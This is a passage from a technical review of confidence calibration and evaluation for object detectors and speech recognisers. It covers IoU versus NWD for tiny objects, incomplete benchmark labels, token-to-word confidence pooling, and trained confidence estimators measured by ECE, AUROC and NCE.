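The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. If a 4-by-4 box is shifted two pixels sideways from an object of the same size, the two share 8 pixels and together cover 24, so the IoU is 0.33, compared with 0.67 for the 10-by-10 box. For two boxes of the same size, with width w, a sideways shift of d pixels gives an IoU of (w − d)/(w + d). A two-pixel shift therefore fails the 0.5 threshold whenever the box is less than six pixels wide.

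Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, ran into this problem with infrared pictures taken from drones at heights of 60 to 130 metres. The median person fills a box of 12 by 19 pixels, and the smallest fill about 4 by 12. Adding a penalty during training for the gap between a box's confidence and its correctness can improve calibration. If IoU defines correctness, though, the penalty lowers the confidence of boxes that visibly sit on a person.

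Zhang and Su replaced IoU in this penalty with the normalised Wasserstein distance (NWD), which despite its name is a similarity score. It treats each box as a bell-shaped blob and measures how far apart the two blobs are:

W² = dx² + dy² + (difference in width / 2)² + (difference in height / 2)²
NWD = exp(−W / C)

Here dx and dy are the distances between the centres, and C is a typical object size in the training data, 15.6 pixels. A 4-by-12 box that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically has an IoU of 0.30 but an NWD of 0.87. For a 32-by-96 box with the same shift, both scores are about 0.87.

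Among the boxes with an IoU below 0.5 and no other person nearby to confuse the match, 83.8% had an NWD above 0.5. Zhang and Su count these as correct detections, but the cut-off is very lenient. A box of the right size passes if its centre is within 10.8 pixels (15.6 × ln 2) of the person's centre, so a four-pixel-wide box centred ten pixels to one side of a person would count as correct without touching them. The training penalty uses the continuous score, so it doesn't depend on this cut-off.

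The table gives the calibration error for the images in which people stood out least from the background. Each column is a training method, and each row is a rule for judging the detector.

| Rule used in the test | No penalty | IoU penalty | NWD penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.069 | 0.076 | 0.071 |
| NWD | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.086 |
| Centre within 3 pixels | 0.105 | 0.120 | 0.111 |

The NWD penalty beats the IoU penalty under every rule, while detection accuracy hardly changes. But training without any penalty does best under two of the three rules. The error in the table is an average absolute gap, which has the same bias towards certainty as question-answer trust when the verdict is yes or no. The Brier score doesn't have this bias. Under the centre rule, it was 0.0419 with no penalty, 0.0455 with the IoU penalty and 0.0415 with the NWD penalty. These results are good evidence that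 IoU is a harmful training target for tiny objects, and weak evidence that the NWD penalty is better than none.

### Forecasts have no single right answer

A forecast of peak electricity demand will almost never match the outcome exactly, and counting any forecast within 10 megawatts as correct would set an arbitrary threshold, like the IoU threshold in object detection. Testers instead ask for a full probability distribution and check whether outcomes fall in each range about as often as predicted.

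If a forecaster gives a 10% quantile and a 90% quantile for demand every day for 100 days, demand should be below the lower quantile on about 10 days, above the upper one on about 10, and between them on about 80. If demand is between them on 80 days and above the upper one on the other 20, the interval has the right coverage but both quantiles are too low. A single day isn't enough to judge a quantile, because demand will exceed even a perfect forecaster's 90% quantile about one day in ten.

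### When the reference is wrong

All the rules for words and boxes assume that the reference is correct. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, checked this for four widely used detection datasets by labelling them again. Annotators first clicked on every object they could find, in three rounds. Others then drew the boxes, and at least 11 people voted on the class of each object. (For part of one dataset, Cityscapes, they kept the old boxes and only added new ones.)

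The number of labelled objects rose by 40% on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and by 60% on KITTI, which contains street scenes. On COCO, Penquitt and colleagues counted 16,219 missing boxes, 7,736 badly placed ones and only 254 with the wrong class. Some of the missing boxes reflect a different convention more than a mistake, because COCO's annotators could draw one box around a crowd and KITTI has "don't care" regions where nobody labelled anything. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels high, with at least 80% of the votes for one class, leaves 2,685 missing boxes on COCO.

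The table shows how the new labels changed the mAP of six detectors, in percent.

| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, new | KITTI, original | KITTI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| YOLO-World | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

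Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable, which is fair for COCO, where only adjacent models swap places. The description doesn't fit KITTI, where the three leading models fall below Grounding DINO. Those three had trained on KITTI's original labels and probably learned to leave out the objects its annotators left out.

Missing labels also distort measurements of calibration. Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes with confidence 0.8 and 80 of them are on real objects. If the annotators overlooked 10 of those objects, the tester counts 70 correct boxes and calls a well-calibrated detector overconfident. Recalibrating it against these labels would make it underconfident.

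Some detections count as false positives only because the labels are wrong or incomplete. Penquitt and colleagues examined the most confident Grounding DINO boxes that counted as false positives under the original labels. At the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall, 57% of these boxes on KITTI and 38% on COCO pointed to a fault in the labels. Isotonic regression cut Grounding DINO's ECE on COCO from 0.030 to 0.0002, but this was measured with the original, incomplete labels, so it shows that confidence closely matches accuracy as judged by those labels.

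The votes also allowed the detectors' uncertainty to be compared with that of humans. Even for correctly located boxes on COCO, 25% to 75% of a detector's probability, depending on the detector, would have to move to another class (or to "background") to match the annotators' votes. This distance had almost no correlation with AP (−0.02), so more accurate detectors were not generally closer to human judgement.

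### When annotators disagree

Experts sometimes disagree about which objects are in an image. In *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (Campi, Tondo and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked the healthy organoids (small lab-grown clusters of tumour tissue) in 80 microscope images. One marked about 60 per image and the other about 40. Their agreement, measured as an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), was 0.63, which implies that about 30 boxes per image matched. If a detector copied the first expert perfectly, about half of its boxes would be correct according to the second.

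Campi and colleagues used the disagreement to set confidence. They trained ten models on each expert's labels and averaged the confidences of all 20, using zero for any model that didn't report the organoid. An organoid that only one expert would mark therefore gets a middling confidence. On 20 further images that the experts had labelled together, the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.15 for 20 models trained on a random mix of both experts' labels. Accuracy was similar. The test set is small, but the result held for every ensemble size they tried.

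The two experts corrected the output of an existing detector instead of labelling the images from scratch, which saves time but can bias the reference towards that detector. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), several analysts likewise produced the reference transcripts by correcting the recogniser's own output. Any machine error that such reviewers miss counts as a correct output, often a high-confidence one. Penquitt and colleagues measured the related effect of suggesting a class to annotators. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggested class got 90% of the votes when annotators saw the suggestion and 73% when they didn't. On KITTI, the suggestion made no clear difference.

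### Truth that arrives late or never

Forecasters can check a prediction of tomorrow's demand once the actual demand is known, but checking transcripts and bounding boxes takes paid annotation. Penquitt and colleagues commissioned 5,000 hours of it. Each COCO object took roughly 35 seconds for the box and the first 11 votes, not counting the time to find the object. Few organisations will do this for every new city or camera, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy without labels.

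Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, estimate a detector's mAP by comparing the boxes it keeps with those it discards. Most detectors generate many overlapping candidate boxes and keep only the most confident one in each cluster. Confident candidates crowded around a confident final box suggest a correct detection. A low-confidence final box that closely agrees with its discarded neighbours suggests that the detector has repeatedly predicted a box where there is no object. Yoo and colleagues fitted a linear regression from these two signals to mAP on altered versions of labelled datasets, then tested it on a dataset left out of the fitting.

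The mAP estimates were typically off by 4.6 percentage points for vehicles and 3.6 for pedestrians, compared with 6.9 and 6.0 for the best earlier methods. True mAP on the corrupted vehicle images ranged from near 0 to about 40, so the estimates were accurate enough to detect a severe failure in fog, but not to tell which of two similar detectors was better.

Manoharan and colleagues compare detectors by making several altered copies of an image, for example with added noise, and preferring the detector whose boxes stay in place. They set aside 822 of 1,000 images as near-ties, and on the remaining 178 this preference agreed with the labelled F1 score 93% of the time. A detector that makes the same mistake on every copy, such as putting a box around a tree it should ignore, would also look stable.

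For speech, *Read What You Hear* (2026) describes quality estimation, in which a separate model learns to predict measures such as WER without a reference transcript. The recogniser's own confidence is easier to obtain, but according to the paper, it is often too high.

Such estimates can't replace labels in a test of trust. They give one number for a whole transcript or dataset, but ECE and the Brier score require each word or box to be marked correct or incorrect. Several of the estimates also use the model's confidence as an input, so checking that confidence against them would be circular.

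## Word confidence from a speech recogniser's own probabilities

After using an alignment to mark each word of a transcript right or wrong, the tester still needs a confidence for each one. Most recognisers today compute probabilities for word fragments, called tokens, so someone has to choose how to convert token probabilities into word confidences.

### Lattices and confusion networks

Older recognisers searched over whole words and produced a lattice, a graph in which every path is a candidate transcript with a probability. A word's posterior probability is the total probability of the paths that contain it at that point in the recording. *Finding consensus in speech recognition* (Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, 2000) described how to simplify a lattice into a confusion network, a row of slots that each hold a few competing words and their posterior probabilities.

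Suppose a lattice has three paths: "a pump" with probability 0.4, "the pump" with 0.3 and "the pumps" with 0.3. The most probable transcript is "a pump". But "the" has a posterior of 0.6 and "pump" has 0.7, so taking the most probable word in each position gives "the pump", which has 0.7 expected word errors, compared with 0.9 for "a pump". Mangu and colleagues built confusion networks to reduce word errors in this way, and the posteriors also serve as word confidences. Recognisers such as Whisper don't produce a lattice, so their users must start from token probabilities.

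### Probabilities for tokens

A modern recogniser usually builds a transcript one token at a time. At each step it computes a softmax probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the audio x and the tokens already chosen. The probability of a transcript with L tokens is the product over the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, x)

There are too many possible transcripts to compare them all, so beam search keeps a few candidates, extends each with possible next tokens, and retains the extensions with the highest total probability so far. Suppose an engineer says "grey tape", which sounds almost the same as "great ape", and the search keeps two candidates.

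| First token | Second token | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|
| "great", 0.55 | "ape", 0.50 | 0.275 |
| "grey", 0.40 | "tape", 0.90 | 0.360 |

Beam search returns "grey tape". Taking the most probable token at each step would have produced "great ape".

Some recognisers instead compute probabilities for each short slice of audio and output a blank when a slice adds no token. A CTC (connectionist temporal classification) model predicts the output for each slice from the audio alone, while a transducer also uses the tokens it has already produced.

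The simplest token confidence is the softmax probability of the chosen token, here 0.40 for "grey". The main alternative is the entropy of the softmax output over the vocabulary:

H = −Σ p_v ln p_v

Entropy H is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches ln V when V tokens share it equally, so 1 − H/ln V is a confidence between 0 and 1. It depends on the whole distribution but not on which token the search chose, so "great" and "grey" would get the same score. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, found that the chosen token's probability detected wrong tokens slightly better than entropy did. On recordings of meetings, the area under the precision-recall curve was 74.6% for probability and 71.7% for entropy. They explain that entropy reflects the chance of an error at that position, while the probability concerns the particular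 token.

Many recognisers give almost every token a probability close to 1, which leaves little room to separate right from wrong. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, spread the scores out with Tsallis entropy, which raises each probability to a power α between 0 and 1:

H_α = (Σ p_v^α − 1) / (1 − α)

The power makes small probabilities count for more. Their preferred confidence score is e^(−H_α) with α = 1/3, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and the top one has probability 0.99. The confidence is 0.73 if one other token has the remaining 0.01, and 0.22 if ten others share it equally. A score of 0.22 doesn't mean a 22% chance of being right, so the score needs recalibration before anyone reads it as a probability.

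### From tokens to words

Suppose a recogniser writes "submersible" as three tokens with probabilities 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90, and "pump" as one token with probability 0.75. The word confidence depends on the rule for combining token probabilities.

| Pooling rule | "submersible" | "pump" |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Adding the logarithms (−0.05, −0.51 and −0.11) gives −0.67, the logarithm of the product, so the sum ranks words as the product does. The mean ranks "submersible" above "pump" because the two confident tokens offset the doubtful one.

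The product of the token probabilities has the clearest meaning, because it is the probability of that token sequence given the audio and the preceding transcript. But it can understate the probability of the word. In *Pisets*, Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) point out that Whisper can write "cat" as one token or as "C" plus "at", with further versions for capitals, and the probability of the spoken word is divided among them.

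*An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Oneață, Caranica and colleagues, 2021) compared the rules on four speech datasets, using one recogniser trained on 960 hours of audiobooks from the LibriSpeech collection. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct words from incorrect ones, with log-probability as the token score.

| Test set | Word error rate | Sum | Minimum | Mean |
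|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.809 |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 6.0% | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.805 |
| TED talks | 13.3% | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.803 |
| Common Voice | 28.6% | 0.648 | 0.627 | 0.609 |

The sum and minimum beat the mean overall, though the three were nearly equal on TED talks. The differences were statistically significant in a test that pooled twelve results, from three metrics on each dataset. The metrics overlap heavily, so this is weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be. The sum and minimum probably did better because words with more tokens were more often wrong, and the mean doesn't account for the number of tokens.

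Improving the token probabilities helped more than changing the pooling rule. On the TED talks, summed entropy had an AUROC of 0.776. Temperature scaling raised it to 0.835, and adding an average over 64 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off, raised it to 0.855. Temperature scaling can change the ranking of words here because it reshapes each token's distribution before pooling.

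Later results show that the mean does not always do worse. With Tsallis entropy on the harder LibriSpeech set, Laptev and Ginsburg got an AUROC of 0.903 from the mean and 0.880 from the minimum for a CTC model. For a transducer, the minimum did better, with 0.859 against 0.795 for the mean. They also found that longer words were more often wrong. The transducer's error rate was 1% for words of one or two tokens and 7.6% for words of more than six. However, about three quarters of all words had only one or two tokens, which limits how much the choice of pooling rule can matter.

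Bondarenko and colleagues tested Whisper-large-v3, which was trained much more widely than the 2021 recogniser, on seven Russian lecture recordings. Minimum and sum again did better than the mean. Marking about 5% of the words as uncertain caught 35% of the errors, not counting words missing from the transcript. They also tried marking words where Whisper disagreed with a second recogniser, or with its own transcript of a slowed-down recording, but neither method was reliably better than using Whisper's token probabilities. Whisper computes these probabilities anyway, and they are useful to someone correcting a lecture transcript by hand.

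Conversation recorded from across a room is harder. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) looked for tokens that a speaker should repeat. They counted a token as wrong if it differed from the same recogniser's transcript of a close-microphone recording. On meeting recordings, with thresholds at which 70% of flagged tokens were wrong, plain entropy found only 4.0% of the wrong tokens, while their separately trained estimator found 32.5%. On one set of dinner-party recordings, entropy found slightly more than the estimator at the same precision, 11.0% against 10.0%.

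### Confidence in a whole transcript

Multiplying all the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole transcript, which shrinks with length. If every token has probability 0.98, a transcript of 20 tokens has probability 0.67 and one of 200 tokens has 0.018. The product is a reasonable guide to whether a transcript is free of errors, since a longer transcript has more chances to contain one, but it is a poor way to compare the quality of transcripts of different lengths.

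The usual fix is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) uses the geometric mean of word scores to decide which sentences a language model should correct. The mean can hide a serious mistake. If 49 tokens in a transcript have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.93, while the product is 0.03.

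Looking at only one transcript also ignores the alternatives, so Malinin and Gales studied the entropy of the distribution over all transcripts. Nobody can compute this entropy exactly, but a tester can estimate it by drawing transcripts at random from the recogniser's probabilities and averaging their negative log-probabilities per token. Random sampling needs too many draws, so Malinin and Gales instead used the candidates from beam search, weighted by probability.

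They also trained six copies of a recogniser from different random starting points. Such an ensemble can separate two kinds of uncertainty. If two models each give "grey" and "great" a probability of 0.5, the audio itself may be ambiguous. If one gives "grey" 0.99 and the other gives "great" 0.99, the average for each word is also 0.5, but the models disagree, which suggests that the training data didn't determine which word is right. The disagreement equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions.

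To test these measures, Malinin and Gales replaced transcripts with correct ones, starting with the most uncertain, and recorded how quickly the word error rate fell. They scored each measure on a scale where 0 matches replacing transcripts in random order and 100 matches replacing them in a perfect order.

| Test set | Transcript log-probability | Average token entropy | Best measure of disagreement |
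|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 65.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 71.7 | 68.8 | 67.4 |
| Meetings | 66.8 | 57.2 | 63.5 |

All three columns use the ensemble's averaged probabilities, and the simplest measure performs best. Disagreement between the models was no better at finding bad transcripts, and nearly all the measures were about equally good at flagging unfamiliar recordings, such as French speech given to the English recogniser. Averaging improved the transcripts themselves, cutting the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech from 5.6% to 4.2%. For speech recognition, an ensemble is useful mainly because its averaged probabilities are better, but running six models to get them takes a lot of computation.

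### When the search overrules the most probable token

In the "grey tape" example, beam search chose "grey" because the two tokens together had the highest probability, but the confidence of "grey" is still 0.40, its probability at its own step. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, call this a mismatch between local and global scores. A token that ranks r-th at its step can have a confidence of at most 1/r, because r − 1 other tokens have at least the same probability and the probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. A correct token that ranked third therefore can't have a confidence above 1/3, however well it fits the rest of the sentence.

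The ceiling alone doesn't prove that the confidence is too low. In a perfectly calibrated recogniser, "grey" would be right 40% of the time, because the probability at its step already takes every possible continuation into account. Jia and Van hamme found, however, that their recogniser was underconfident about some tokens and overconfident about others. Its search also combined an attention-based decoder, which predicts tokens one after another, with a CTC model. The softmax confidence came from the decoder alone, so it left out some of the evidence used to choose the transcript.

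The table gives the softmax calibration errors for clean LibriSpeech recordings. Word confidence is the mean over the word's tokens.

| Recogniser | Token ECE | Token MCE | Word ECE | Word MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and CTC combined | 1.75% | 20.0% | 1.67% | 17.9% |
| Attention only | 1.47% | 16.1% | 1.14% | 21.2% |
| CTC only | 1.40% | 15.7% | 2.08% | 19.0% |
| Transducer | 3.14% | 21.5% | 2.57% | 25.6% |

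Average errors are small because most tokens are right and have high confidence. The maximum errors are large because they occur in the groups with unusual confidence, where a tester would look for mistakes first. Removing the CTC component lowered the maximum error for tokens but raised it for words, so the combined search explains only part of the problem. On Common Voice, which the combined recogniser had not trained on, the word ECE rose to 23.8%. Jia and Van hamme's remedy is a small, separately trained estimator that receives each token's rank along with its score.

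When beam search chooses a lower-ranked token, that token is sometimes wrong. *Beyond WER* (2025) gives a Turkish example in which Whisper's top-ranked token was the correct start of "Silahlar" ("weapons"), but beam search chose another token and ended with "Selamun Aleykum" ("peace be upon you").

### Overconfidence in noise

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, measured how Whisper's token confidence changes as noise increases. They mixed 400 test sentences with noise that had the spectrum and rhythm of speech but no words. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from +10 to −18 decibels (dB). At 0 dB, speech and noise are equally powerful, and below that, the noise is stronger.

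They called a token overconfident if it was wrong and had a softmax probability of at least 0.7. To correct this, they trained two networks together. The first is a small classifier that uses the token probabilities and a summary of the audio to flag tokens that are probably overconfident. The second lowers the confidence of each flagged token by picking a temperature above 1 for it, and leaves the other tokens unchanged.

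| Signal-to-noise ratio | Overconfident tokens, before | After | ECE, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 5.0% | 3.9% | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| 0 to 5 dB | 5.0% | 3.9% | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| −5 to 0 dB | 5.1% | 3.8% | 0.038 | 0.076 |
| −10 to −5 dB | 8.1% | 5.4% | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| −15 to −10 dB | 12.7% | 7.6% | 0.112 | 0.061 |
| −18 to −15 dB | 22.4% | 10.2% | 0.240 | 0.135 |

Even a calibrated recogniser gets a fifth of its tokens at 0.8 confidence wrong, so the share of overconfident tokens doesn't measure calibration on its own. Some of the increase in that share reflects more errors, but ECE also rises steeply below −10 dB, which shows that confidence does become less trustworthy. Word errors start to rise at a lower noise level, about 0 dB, so over a range of moderate noise Whisper makes more mistakes but its confidence falls roughly to match.

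From −18 to −5 dB, the remedy cut ECE from 0.086 to 0.036, while choosing a separate temperature for each noise level cut it only to 0.082. Between −5 and 0 dB, however, the remedy doubled the ECE, which is hard to reconcile with Huo and colleagues' description of the harm as mild. They trained it only on recordings at −5 dB or worse, and only about 30% of the tokens it flagged were overconfident, so in moderate noise it probably lowers many confidences that were already about right. It also barely improved how well confidence separated right tokens from wrong ones.

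Before the analysis, Huo and colleagues removed transcripts that looked invented, using Whisper's built-in checks such as average log-probability. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) found these checks poor at detecting invented text, with an F1 score of 23.6%.

### Recognisers built on language models

Some newer recognisers feed encoded audio into a large language model. Most of these still generate text from left to right, so the token scores and pooling rules above apply. *Decoding Strategies for Diffusion-Based ASR* (Yeo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies an exception, a recogniser that combines Whisper's audio encoder with a diffusion language model. The diffusion model starts with a row of masked positions and predicts many of them at once. In each round, it keeps the tokens whose confidence exceeds a threshold and predicts the rest again.

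With a threshold of 0.95, the best setting had a word error rate of 2.81% on clean LibriSpeech. A conventional left-to-right model had 2.78% but took 1.6 times as long. When Yeo and colleagues fixed one token at a time, 94.8% of the tokens in clean speech had confidence above 0.90. The underlying language model exceeded that level for 72.0% of tokens in maths problems and 44.1% in news summaries. The researchers used confidence to speed up transcription and did not test its calibration, although the low error rate implies that most of the confident tokens were right. Pooling token probabilities into a word confidence needs more care with such a model, because tokens fixed in the same round are predicted without conditioning on one another, so the product of their probabilities is no longer the probability of the word.

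Judging confidence from token probabilities is harder in audio language models, which answer questions about a recording. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) tested three of these models on four benchmarks of audio understanding and reasoning. Entropy estimated from the probabilities of ten sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.72. Semantic entropy, which first groups the answers by meaning, reached 0.67 to 0.84 and was better in all twelve comparisons. No method was consistently best on tests with unanswerable questions or questions about sounds that weren't in the recording.

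These results concern question answering, so they don't show that semantic entropy would improve a transcript. An answer can have many correct wordings, and the model divides its token probabilities among them, whereas a transcript has far fewer. Malinin and Gales found a similar contrast between speech recognition and translation. On the scale from 0 to 100, log-probability scored 66 to 72 for transcripts and 39 to 46 for translations. Part of that gap arises because the scoring of translations penalises good wordings that differ from the reference.

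## Trained confidence estimators for speech and how they are tested

A recogniser's token probabilities need pooling and rescaling before they can be read as the chance that a word is correct, and the results are uneven. The alternative is to train a second, usually much smaller network, called a confidence estimation module, on examples of correctly and incorrectly recognised words. The module uses the finished transcript and numbers the recogniser computed while producing it to predict the probability that each token or word is correct, without changing the transcript.

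### Inputs, labels and loss

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, built such a module for a recogniser that predicts one token at a time. For each token, the module takes three vectors from the recogniser: a summary of the stretch of audio the recogniser was using, its internal state, and its representation of the chosen token. One layer of 256 units and a sigmoid function turn these into a number between 0 and 1. The module adds 0.4% to the recogniser's 184 million parameters.

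The labels come from aligning each transcript with its reference. If the speaker said "shut the valve now" and the recogniser wrote "shut a valve now", the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1. Inserted words also get 0, and deleted words get no label.

Training minimises the binary cross-entropy between the labels c and the predicted confidences p over the T tokens of a transcript:

L = −(1/T) Σ [c_t ln p_t + (1 − c_t) ln(1 − p_t)]

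This is the average log score, a proper scoring rule. The recogniser's parameters stay fixed. Recognisers make few mistakes on recordings they were trained on, so the module has few wrong tokens to learn from. Li and colleagues blanked out more of the training audio than usual to cause more errors, and used eight candidate transcripts of each recording.

Labels for tokens can be wrong even when the alignment is right. A recogniser may split "morning" into "mor" and "ning" while the reference splits it into "morn" and "ing", and then both tokens count as errors even though the word is correct. *Learning Word-Level Confidence for Subword End-to-End ASR* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by aligning whole words. Its module gives one confidence per word, at the word's last token, and can use the audio and the earlier tokens. A fuller version also compares up to eight candidate transcripts,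 since a word that appears in most of them is more likely to be right. *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for RNN Transducers* (Wang, Soltau and colleagues, 2021) instead copies each word's label to all of its tokens, which gives the module more examples of errors, and averages the predictions.

### Normalised cross entropy

Most of these papers report normalised cross entropy (NCE), a measure that speech researchers used long before neural recognisers. It compares the log score of the confidences with the log score of a constant guess. Suppose m of the M words in a transcript are right, so the share right is q = m/M. Giving every word the confidence q would cost

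H = −m ln q − (M − m) ln(1 − q)

The confidences p that the recogniser actually gave cost

H_p = −Σ ln p (over right words) − Σ ln(1 − p) (over wrong words)

and NCE = (H − H_p) / H.

Suppose a recognizer gets nine of ten words right. Then H = −9 ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = 3.25. If each correct word has confidence 0.95 and the wrong one has 0.40, then H_p = −9 ln 0.95 − ln 0.60 = 0.97, and the NCE is (3.25 − 0.97)/3.25 = 0.70. The table gives three other cases.

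| Confidence of the nine right words | Confidence of the wrong word | NCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.44 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.63 | 1 |

NCE is 1 for perfect confidences and has no lower limit. It is negative whenever the confidences do worse than the constant guess, which can happen through overconfidence (the third row) or underconfidence (the fourth). The confidences in the fourth row still separate the wrong word perfectly from the right ones, so a negative NCE doesn't mean that the scores are uninformative. The constant guess is harder to beat than it looks because it uses the share of words that are right, which, as NIST's *A Tutorial introduction to the ideas behind Normalized cross-entropy* notes, isn't available to a recogniser in advance.

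Like any log score, NCE heavily penalizes confident errors. NIST's scoring software replaces a confidence of 1 with 0.9999999 to keep the result finite. If ten words all had a confidence of 1 and one was wrong, the NCE would still be about −4.

### What the first modules achieved

On clean audiobook recordings, Li and colleagues measured a token NCE of −0.195 for softmax confidence and 0.189 for their module. They then fitted a rising piecewise linear function to held-out recordings and used it to adjust both sets of scores, which raised the NCE to 0.166 for softmax and 0.344 for the module. The adjustment didn't change how the tokens ranked by confidence, so the area under the precision-recall curve stayed at 0.976 for softmax and 0.990 for the module. Much of the module's initial advantage in NCE therefore came from differences in calibration that a simple adjustment could remove, but the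 module still scored higher on both measures.

The negative softmax score probably came from label smoothing, a training technique that here taught the recogniser to give the correct token a probability of about 0.8 instead of 1. That is too low for clean speech, where well over 80% of tokens are correct, but about right for the harder recordings, where the word error rate was 21.6%. Without label smoothing, NCE rose to 0.106 on the clean recordings and fell from 0.131 to −0.131 on the harder ones. Word errors also increased, so turning label smoothing off is a poor way to improve the confidence scores.

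Qiu and colleagues tested their modules on about 14,000 spoken Google searches. Softmax confidence had an NCE of 0.241, and a module like the one from 2020 had 0.269. Replacing part of that module with a transformer raised NCE only to 0.280. A transformer trained on whole-word labels reached 0.367, so correcting the labels helped more than improving the network. Comparing eight candidate transcripts raised NCE further, to 0.425.

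The gain was largest in Wang and colleagues' tests on medical dictation, where doctors need to catch misheard drug names. Softmax confidence had an NCE of 0.01, hardly better than the constant guess, and an ECE of 0.27. Temperature scaling improved these to 0.07 and 0.12, and the trained module to 0.40 and 0.05. The module can do more than rescale the softmax confidence because it also has information about the audio and the neighbouring words. Removing the layer that connects neighbouring tokens lowered its NCE to 0.21.

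### A whole recogniser as the estimator

Later work has tried both much larger and much smaller estimators. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, turned a copy of Whisper into an estimator. They replaced its output layer, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with one that gives a single number. The modified model takes the audio and the finished transcript, and its output at a word's last token is the confidence for that word. They kept the audio encoder fixed and trained the rest on about 1,700 hours of English from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings.

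The table gives the AUROC on five of their nine test sets. All the transcripts came from the large version of Whisper. The module is a reimplementation of the one by Qiu and colleagues.

| Test set | Word error rate | Softmax | Module | Adapted Whisper, tiny | Adapted Whisper, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 10.1% | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.6% | 0.783 | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.922 |
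| VoxPopuli, English | 7.1% | 0.736 | 0.706 | 0.733 | 0.773 |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 25.5% | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.865 | 0.898 |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 7.9% | 0.794 | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.863 |

By AUROC, the module did worse than softmax on five of the nine datasets, although Aggarwal and colleagues write that it beats softmax on all of them. The module was trained only on Common Voice, and on unfamiliar material the recogniser's plain probabilities were often more reliable. The large adapted Whisper was best on all nine datasets, including three languages that its confidence training didn't cover. This is probably because Whisper was originally trained on 680,000 hours of speech. The adapted model also outperformed another company's own estimator on that company's transcripts, with an AUROC of 0.938 against 0.862. However, it requires running a second large network on every recording.

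Aggarwal and colleagues recalibrated all the confidence scores before computing NCE, so the paper's NCE values don't show how well calibrated the estimator is without that step.

### Eight numbers from the beam search

Jia and Van hamme's score-and-rank module, from 2026, uses only eight numbers for each token: its log-probability, its rank among the possible tokens at that step, the summed log-probabilities of the tokens before it and of those after it, and the four highest scores at that step. They include the rank because beam search can choose a token that wasn't the most probable one at its step. The network has one hidden layer of 64 units and about 600 parameters, while the other trained modules in their tests had between 70,000 and 7.4 million.

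A version for whole words uses five numbers: the word's total score, the worst rank among its tokens, the total scores before and after it, and its number of tokens. An ordinary beam search provides all five, so the same design works for recognisers with very different internals, although the estimator must be trained separately for each one.

### When the metrics disagree

Jia and Van hamme trained the module on 100 hours of clean audiobooks and tested it on other clean audiobooks and on American speakers from Common Voice. The recogniser had been trained only on audiobooks, and its word error rate was 4.6% on the clean test set and 45.8% on Common Voice.

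| Test | Confidence | ECE | MCE | AUROC | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, tokens | Softmax | 1.75% | 20.04% | 0.919 | 0.301 |
| | Score and rank | 0.30% | 4.50% | 0.923 | 0.383 |
| Clean, words | Softmax | 1.67% | 17.91% | 0.931 | 0.336 |
| | Score and rank | 0.35% | 8.17% | 0.899 | 0.356 |
| Common Voice, tokens | Softmax | 15.99% | 34.77% | 0.853 | −0.029 |
| | Score and rank | 9.54% | 19.59% | 0.866 | 0.248 |
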